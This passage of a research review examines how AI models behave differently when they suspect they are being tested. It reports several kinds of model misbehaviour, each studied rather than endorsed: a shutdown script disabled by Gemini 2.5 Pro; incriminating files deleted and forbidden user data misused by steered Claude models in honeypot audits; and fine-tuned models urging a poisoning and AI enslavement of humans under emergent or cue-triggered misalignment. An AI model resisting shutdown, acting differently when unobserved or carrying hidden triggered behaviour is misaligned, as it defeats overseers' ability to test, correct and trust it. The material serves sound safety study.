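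They also compared vectors from two methods, the usual difference between averages and the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the outputs differed only slightly on the trait, by at most 0.27 standard deviations. This similarity counts as evidence only where each vector clearly changed the trait by itself, since two vectors that did nothing would also produce similar outputs.

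Other studies also found that different directions can produce the same behaviour. For each behaviour, Braun made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders and the logit lens changed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both produced the intended topic.

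Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that a steering vector's effect does not show that the vector represents a concept. They describe this limitation as "representational, not functional", and do not conclude that steering fails. Researchers would need other evidence or further assumptions to choose between vectors with the same effect, such as the assumption that a model represents each concept sparsely. Makelov's checks on edited facts are one source of such evidence, as they compared a direction's effect with what the model normally does.

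### Medical hazards that a probe can read

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether two language models could identify pat ients' messages that needed urgent help, using 400 cases of which 144 were hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards (45 per cent), yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The information seemed to be inside the model, so the researchers tried four ways of getting the model to use it.

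The first used Steerling-8B, a model whose makers built more than 33,000 labelled concepts into it so that people could adjust them. The other three used Qwen. One clamped the 20 autoencoder features most closely associated with hazards. The remaining two added a vector, at neighbouring layers, computed from the difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. This table gives the main results:

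| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random built-in concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than changing random ones. The strongest steering vector corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 that had been detected before. The researchers had computed the vector from the same cases, which should have improved its results. These counts leave out any harmless messages that steering turned into false alarms.

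Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They subtract 45 per cent, the share of hazards that Qwen flagged, from 98.2 per cent, the chance that the probe ranks a hazard above a harmless case. These are different kinds of quantity, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

The probe's score may also partly reflect where the cases came from. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients and included only 12 hazards. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The source can't explain the whole score, though, because to reach 0.982 overall, the probe must have ranked at least about 93 per cent of the hazard and non-hazard pairs correctly among the physician's cases.

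A third problem is that about half of the Qwen errors that the methods were meant to correct were not errors. The researchers counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained certain keywords. This missed answers that, for example, advised someone to contact the patient's doctor instead of telling the patient to call. Under better rules, Qwen had caught about 105 of the 144 hazards, not 65. The steering vectors therefore partly captured a difference in wording.

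Some of the tools were also weak. The team had to train its own autoencoder, using only the 400 cases. About 1,450 of its features were active at a time, compared with about 10 in Jørgensen and Hansen's autoencoders. Clamping random features changed none of the results either, so the intervention may have been too small to matter. Each method also acted on a single layer, and Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

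The failures are therefore poor evidence that nobody could correct such errors from inside a model, since even someone with a correct account of how Qwen makes these decisions might have failed with this autoencoder. But the study also shows that the researchers had no such account. They knew that the activations distinguish hazards from harmless cases, which is evidence of an association, but not which later steps use that information or why those steps sometimes fail to produce a warning. Knowing this would have let them choose where to intervene. Instead, they could only try different layers and strengths and count the results.

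The probe may still be useful for flagging messages for a person to check, as Basu and colleagues suggest. For this, the probe only has to keep working on new messages, even if Qwen doesn't use what the probe detects.

### From one model to another

A steering vector from one model usually can't be added to another because the models' activation vectors differ in length. Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 activations at each token position in a layer, while Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the same entry in the vector may play quite different roles in two separately trained models. The second model might still have a matching direction, and a method that reliably finds the direction in one model might also work in the other.

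Some researchers expect different models to learn similar features, an idea they call universality. Under the strong form, all models converge on the same basic features. Under the weak form, the features depend on a model's task, data and design, so only similar models will share them. Ronge and colleagues relied on the weak form when they used Llama to test Anthropic's claims about Claude. The coffee feature they found in Llama behaved much like the bridge feature in Claude, so the general method carries over.

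Anthropic had looked for features in the middle of Claude, and Ronge's team found that steering worked best in Llama's middle layers. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and in late layers it had little effect. The useful strength varied by feature. The team used 2 for coffee, 10 for sadness, and as much as 15 to make the model write lists.

The details of steering transfer less well between models. Bhalla and colleagues had to set the strength separately for each model. For more complex topics, such as religion or writing in French, they found that only prompting worked consistently across models. Sprejer and colleagues found that adding a prompt to Auto Steer changed the style more than Auto Steer alone on the smaller Llama model, but less on the larger one.

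Directions may transfer better between closely related models. No autoencoders existed for the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Gemma model, so Wu and colleagues used features from the base version. These features scored about 0.16 for steering, close to the 0.17 for features in the larger model. This is weak evidence, since the models differ in size and neither set of features steered well.

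Even within one model, autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, according to work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. But when Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their own method for choosing features on one layer of Gemma and seven forums, then applied it unchanged to an earlier layer and four more forums, it still found features that steered the model as expected from their labels. They did not test the method on a second model.

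## Steering against test recognition in safety audits of Claude

Basu's team steered a model to correct errors they could already see. In September 2025, Anthropic used steering for a harder task, finding out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations where it could do harm, and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes recognised these situations as contrived. Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test, or refused on those grounds, in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor, an AI model that invents scenarios and plays the other parts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unprompted remarks of this kind in 16.6 per cent of its scenarios,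 compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have been more likely to mention tests without being better at recognising them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests made its good scores hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a non-profit that also tested the model, saw no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12 per cent in other models. But it also found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being tested 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

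Discarding every answer that mentioned a test and counting misbehaviour in the rest could have left Anthropic with too few answers for a precise estimate. In one set of 100 situations, the model mentioned a test in more than 80, leaving fewer than 20 answers. Even with 20 answers, all of them good, the true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 14 per cent. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

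### Fourteen directions and ten controls

Those 100 situations were honeypots: each gave the model a chance to misbehave and apparently get away with it. In one, Claude works for a company and learns from emails that a compliance scan may uncover its own misconduct. Claude could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might be related to recognising tests. Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Less systematic searches produced six more, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The last four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at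 the end of "The following is a real scenario".

They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every position in the text. They set the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the answers coherent, and excluded garbled answers from the counts. These are the results for three sets of situations:

| Test | Mentioned a test, before steering | Misbehaved, before steering | Misbehaved, after steering |
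|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Steering against only some of them produced misbehaviour, mostly at rates between 1 and 5 per cent.

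As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder features. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour. If all ten ran on every honeypot, that makes about 1,000 attempts with no bad actions, so neither chance nor general damage to the model is likely to explain the 8 or 9 bad actions in 100. However, the random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features, while the four vectors made from prompts varied in length, so a longer one could have disturbed the model more than any of the controls did.

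The researchers also steered the model at a lower strength during 50 of the automated auditor's conversations. Steering with two directions, one for "fake or suspicious content" and one for fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and showed little sign of pursuing harmful goals of its own.

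A version of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training was easier to push into misbehaviour than the final one. On the honeypots, it sometimes misbehaved more often than the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

### From 0 to 8 per cent

The experiment became well known partly through Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In that essay, Neel Nanda's team proposed judging methods by their results on proxy tasks. They write that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0 per cent because the model recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action. Subtracting a steering vector then revealed a rate of about 8 per cent.

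Both figures match the system card, but 8 per cent was about the highest result from 14 steering directions on one set of 100 prompts. A count of 8 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent, and the highest of several results tends to be an overestimate. On the other two sets, the same kind of steering produced rates of a few per cent or zero.

Nanda's team also concludes that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". Anthropic attributes only part of the improvement over earlier models to evaluation awareness, because Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 even under the most effective steering. The two models were close on the honeypots, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time, but even then Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 per cent. Anthropic also found no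 evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, although it admits that its search was far from conclusive. Recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

The essay also claims that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, despite years of research on sparse autoencoders. But in the auditor's conversations, one of the two most effective directions was an autoencoder feature.

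### Recognition, mention or caution

Steering *revealed* the 8 per cent only if it removed the model's recognition of the test and changed nothing else. But it may have stopped the model from mentioning the test while the recognition remained, or it may have weakened something else that keeps the model careful.

The evidence suggests that steering changed more than whether the model mentioned being tested. All 14 directions reduced mentions of the test, but several produced no misbehaviour, so not mentioning the test was not enough to change what the model did. In the situation with the incriminating files, the unsteered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test, but the steered model deleted them.

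It is harder to establish whether the recognition itself disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how researchers investigated this in that later model. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They applied it at 50 random points in each answer to a blackmail test, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the unspoken rate remained fairly high.

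This rate is hard to interpret because a few errors by the oracle can inflate it. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation at only 2 per cent of points, 64 per cent of answers would count as aware even if the model never recognised a test. The fall in the rate is therefore better evidence than its level. It suggests that steering reduced recognition, though not by how much.

The remaining possibility is that the directions also represent caution, which would make the steering fat-handed. Anthropic can't exclude this but thinks it unlikely, because the pairs of prompts don't refer to good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to be about ethics. Nanda's team acknowledges the same worry in a footnote and also doubts it applies here.

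Their reasoning is more convincing for the prompts than for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Turning this feature down might make the model less likely to notice wrongdoing in the story, as well as signs that the story is invented. In one of the auditor's conversations, the model had access to data from real users marked "do not use". With the feature turned down, it trained on the data anyway and wrote that it was violating the policy. Believing the scenario was real would not by itself explain this, because misusing real people's data is worse than misusing invented data. The result fits a loss of caution at least as well as it fits a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

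The results on financial crimes suggest that steering did not weaken the model's caution in general. The model rarely mentioned a test in those situations, and steering caused no misbehaviour. A general loss of caution might have led it to commit some crimes. But the temptation may have been so easy to resist that a modest loss of caution would not have shown.

Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. The researchers took ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four features that had grown in training predicted bad answers slightly better than chance, even when measured on the prompt alone. This is some evidence that these features, or something that varies with them, affect the model's normal behaviour. The predictions were weak, so most of the variation must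 have other causes.

One of Nanda's readers asked whether Anthropic had considered steering the other way, so that the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If recognising a test makes the model careful, such steering should make it more careful with real users. It would also be useful to steer against recognition in conversations that show no sign of being tests. If the vector removes only recognition, little should change, but if it removes caution, the model should become more compliant there too.

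### The same method on later models

Sonnet 4.5's training had included situations resembling the honeypots. Anthropic left such situations out when it trained Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. Steering still made Opus 4.5 mention tests less often, but had little effect on how often it misbehaved.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved the controls by using vectors made from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Of the four evaluation-awareness vectors it compared with these controls, only one clearly raised misbehaviour in the auditor's conversations. That vector came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI having a conversation. The steered model misbehaved more often than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

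The largest increases were in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. On the tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero even where mentions of testing fell sharply. Steering did not change the model's scores on two biology tasks, so there was no sign that it had been hiding its ability.

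Anthropic suggests two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results imply. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model recognises misuse, and it would do this with real requests too. In that case, the steering removed one of the model's normal safeguards, and the steered score overstates its willingness to help with misuse. The steering result fits both explanations, although they lead to different predictions about real use.

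Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on that model's card, reports that Anthropic steered against three directions, including one for sensitivity to being monitored, and that this again increased cooperation with misuse. The steering had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In Claude Opus 4.7, steering increased deception more than it had in earlier models. The size and kind of effect therefore vary between models, and nobody has an account that predicts them.

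In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognising tests and mention this less often. Two system cards from June 2026 partly fit his prediction. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, which is not an Opus model, mentions tests considerably more often than its predecessors. Its activations also seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, like Claude Opus 4.8, had significant awareness of being tested that it did not always put into words.

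### Whether partial understanding is enough

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind treats the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a model for the field. The auditors had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, yet they learned something that the ordinary tests had missed. The team therefore advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and to develop complex ones only when those fail.

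The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, and was disappointed with the results. In 2024 it spent much of its time making sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

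Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, took a similar view in 2023. He argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that interpretability tools should help engineers solve practical problems, and he considered an explanation of a network only a hypothesis until someone had used it to predict or change what the network does. Researchers can, for example, plant a fault in a network and see whether a tool helps people find it. By this standard the Sonnet 4.5 audit was a partial success, because it produced a useful warning but had no planted fault to check that warning against.

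Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more basic criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can explain the workings of a huge network briefly enough for a person to grasp, and would rather study its large-scale patterns, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of single molecules. Steering against a broad concept such as "testing" suits this approach fairly well. But work on modular addition shows that at least some small networks can be fully explained, and how far that success extends is still an open question.

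The two sides dispute how much understanding safety work will need, but neither needs to claim that the audit demonstrated understanding. Nanda's team describes the steering as using a model's internals "primarily for control, not understanding".

Defenders of ambitious reverse engineering expect that more will be needed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered Nanda's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowledge of mechanisms is most valuable where behaviour alone cannot separate rival explanations, and that it is more likely to stay useful as models change. Joshi and colleagues' objection that a method may succeed on a proxy task for reasons that don't carry over to the final goal also applies here. For example, a vector that removes caution would produce misbehaviour in the audit without showing how the model acts when it believes that nobody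 is testing it.

A good way to extract secrets from current models is to write the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. One of Nanda's readers suggested that this could stop working with a more capable model, which might notice that it had not written those words. The reader proposed training models to be aware of the trick and testing the method on them. Nanda's team prefers problems that arise naturally in real models, because artificial ones may have quirks of their own.

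One fix from the team's own work transferred only partly to other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first, and added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so they had made a successful prediction without looking inside it. But when the organisation Palisade tried the same instruction on some of OpenAI's Codex models, those models occasionally still resisted.

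Some critics object to the emphasis on near-term tasks. In a comment on the essay, Richard Ngo wrote that it discourages the open-ended curiosity behind the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda's team concedes that this might be true and wants some researchers to follow that kind of curiosity. But it thinks too many already do, and that even they should test their ideas with predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

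How much understanding a safety audit needs depends on its result. When steering makes a model misbehave, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, the developers have a reason to build more realistic tests, whichever explanation is correct. When steering changes nothing, the model may be safe, or it may still recognise the test. To be reassured by that result, the developers would have to know how the model recognises tests and whether steering had stopped it from doing so. That requires much less than a complete account of the network, but more than Anthropic knew about Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

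## Training that changes a model's behaviour: emergent misalignment and automated repair

Developers change a model's behaviour mainly by training it, and the effects can go far beyond the examples they choose. Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues found an extreme case by accident and published it in February 2025.

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that the team was studying how well models can describe what training has done to them. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment, meaning how well its goals fit human values, at 40. The researchers then asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. When they asked harmless questions,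 it advised someone who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The training examples contained nothing like these answers, and the team called the effect emergent misalignment.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, but only about 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48. Before fine-tuning, it almost never answered this way. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had registered the 48 questions in advance and picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better guide.

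The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several controls. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. A model trained on the same insecure code also showed no misalignment when the researchers rewrote the requests to ask for it for teaching purposes. The code therefore caused misalignment only when the requests had not asked for insecure code. The original insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than a model fine-tuned to stop refusing them, yet it gave more malicious answers to harmless questions.

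Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results were, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Developers had by then been fine-tuning language models for years and could reliably teach them narrow skills. If the survey is a fair guide, they had no theory that they could use to predict what else the training might change. A rating of surprise is weaker evidence than a written forecast, though, because people may call a shocking result surprising even if they had thought it possible.

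### Personas inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, and that correct advice on the same subjects did not. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

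1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, the original training on a vast body of text. This gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
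4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules through role-play. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases the researchers limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

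They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. The training rewards insecure code or bad advice, and making a malicious character more active makes both more likely. The character's other habits then show up on unrelated questions. The same reasoning would explain the teaching control, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

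Experiments with reinforcement learning gave some further evidence that the training draws on something already in the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it has no malicious text to copy. Rewarding wrong answers still made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy persona".

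The steering results are less decisive than they look, because Wang's team chose the ten features from 1,000 partly for their effect on the behaviour they were meant to explain. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. The team says its understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited.

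Two papers from 2026 fill some of these gaps. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of persona directions before anyone has made a misaligned version of the model, then tests them against the same number of random directions. Identifying them in advance answers the worry that researchers find such directions only by looking for whatever changed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* finds that directions for four traits, taken from early stages of a model's pretraining, still steer the finished model.

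In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four openly available models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with single features made as many as 62 per cent of a normal model's answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These matches show what the features respond to, but showing that the models learned them from such stories would require removing the stories and training a model again.

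### Predicting the effect before training

Wang's team also repaired the misaligned GPT-4o. They trained it for 35 more steps, each on four examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than it did after training on secure code.

The repair does little to support the persona account, because nearly any account would allow good examples to undo the effect of bad ones. A developer could also make the repair without having heard of personas. Predicting the effect of new examples before training on them is much harder. It requires knowing which properties of the examples matter, and training can then show that the prediction was wrong. A correct prediction would also let developers discard harmful data before it changed the model.

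The toxic persona feature gives an early warning of misalignment, but only after some training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. At 5 per cent, the feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still zero. Someone who trained a model on a small share of bad examples could therefore have had a hint of what a larger share would do.

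Anthropic's persona vectors come closer to prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers start from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and automatically obtain two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages. It is a steering vector for a character trait, and it has the usual reliability problems.

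Anthropic's researchers proposed predicting the effect of training data by measuring how much further the training answers lie along the vector than the answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the model's own answers have average activations of (1, 1), they lie 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 along it. Training answers that average (2, 3) lie 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 along it, a difference of 2.2, so training on them should strengthen the trait. Answers that average (2, 0.5) lie only 1.6 along it, so they should have little effect on the trait even though they also differ from the model's own. For insecure code, the prediction would be that flawed code lies further along a vector for malice than sound code does, although neither mentions malice.

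The researchers also proposed preventing the change by adding the vector to the activations during training and removing the vector afterwards. With the vector present, fitting the training data requires less change to the weights in that direction.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. The original model therefore already contains some information about where misalignment will appear. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training prompts and test questions in fairly similar directions, which may be why the effect spreads. But a predictor like this presumably learns from the alignment scores of already fine-tuned models, which makes it more like Haavelmo's table of speeds than an account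 of the engine. A stricter test would be to predict, before fine-tuning on a kind of data that nobody has tried, which traits will change and by how much.

### Models that stay aligned

The persona account also has to explain why many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on the insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They scored how the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and compared them with models trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, as before, but only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on bad advice strongly misaligned a model with 14 billion weights.

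The timing of the misalignment is another difficulty for the persona account. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, and its misalignment appeared only after that. If adopting a malicious character were the easiest way to learn the task, the character should appear while the model is learning it. A defender of the account could reply that the model learns the narrow skill first, and that the character later lowers the training loss a little more. The account would then be consistent with this order of events, though it did not predict it.

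The delay also means that stopping training early can sometimes prevent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Early stopping is a useful baseline for the feature-based methods because it requires only regular tests and no knowledge of the model's internals.

Other researchers question whether emergent misalignment depends on bad examples. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless statements of preference, some about aesthetics and some scatological. By the usual scoring rule, 5.9 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned in the aesthetic case and 4.5 per cent in the scatological one, compared with the 4.0 per cent they cite for training on insecure code. Wang's team had also noticed that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after a few steps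 of training on harmless answers written by people.

One rival explanation is that almost any unusual training damages the behaviour that developers instilled earlier. It fits these results, but it does not explain why wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o when correct advice generated in the same way did not. Both processes may occur, and the standard score does not separate them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the score changes substantially when researchers apply different judges or thresholds to the same answers, and that it does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper describes why such narrow training has such broad effects as an open question.

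### Repairs that fail when the question changes

Quick repairs have turned out to be less dependable than they first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the misalignment, and later training on risky advice did not bring it back. They then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again, so the cure may have depended on a difference in length that they had not intended. They tested one model and mostly one subject, so their finding does not overturn Wang's result with GPT-4o.

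Betley and several collaborators tested three repairs more directly. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they asked the usual questions and then asked them again with some cue from the training data. In one case, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a string in the programming language Python. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers:

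| Model and training | Usual questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.4% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% | A note that the answer is for a class |

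The last row comes from the control that had seemed to show an innocent request prevents misalignment. For GPT-4.1, an innocent request prevented misalignment only on questions unlike the training requests. GPT-4o's rate of misalignment with the cue was lower, at 0.3 per cent.

The third repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so that the model need not take on a bad character to produce it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most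 of the new models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler unless the prompt included that instruction, in which case they did so nearly every time. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters often made them claim to be Hitler. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back.

Developers who relied on the usual questions would have thought all three repairs had worked. Their control was only local, and it broke down when the wording of a question began to resemble the training data. The results also count against the simplest version of the persona account, in which training strengthens or weakens one character in every context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models also learn personas that appear only in certain contexts.

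In Dubiński's tests, models trained on a mixture with only 5 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in Python. The toxic persona feature, Wang's early warning, became more active at the same percentage, so it may have reflected misalignment that the ordinary questions did not reveal. The two teams mixed in different harmless data, so this remains a conjecture, but researchers could test it by measuring the feature with and without the request for Python.

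### Automated researchers

All these repairs began with a person's idea. In August 2026 an Anthropic team reported that AI agents could look for repairs themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave them ten failures to work on:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
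| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its rules |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it privately represents as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
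| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The models to be repaired were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then searched in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted the code to a monitor that rejected any use of test data or of answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see and build on it.

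Each failure had three to five tests. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across the tests. If a method closes 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gaps, the ordinary average is 0.47 but the geometric mean is 0.33, and a method that fails to improve one of the tests scores zero. This discourages methods that fit a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

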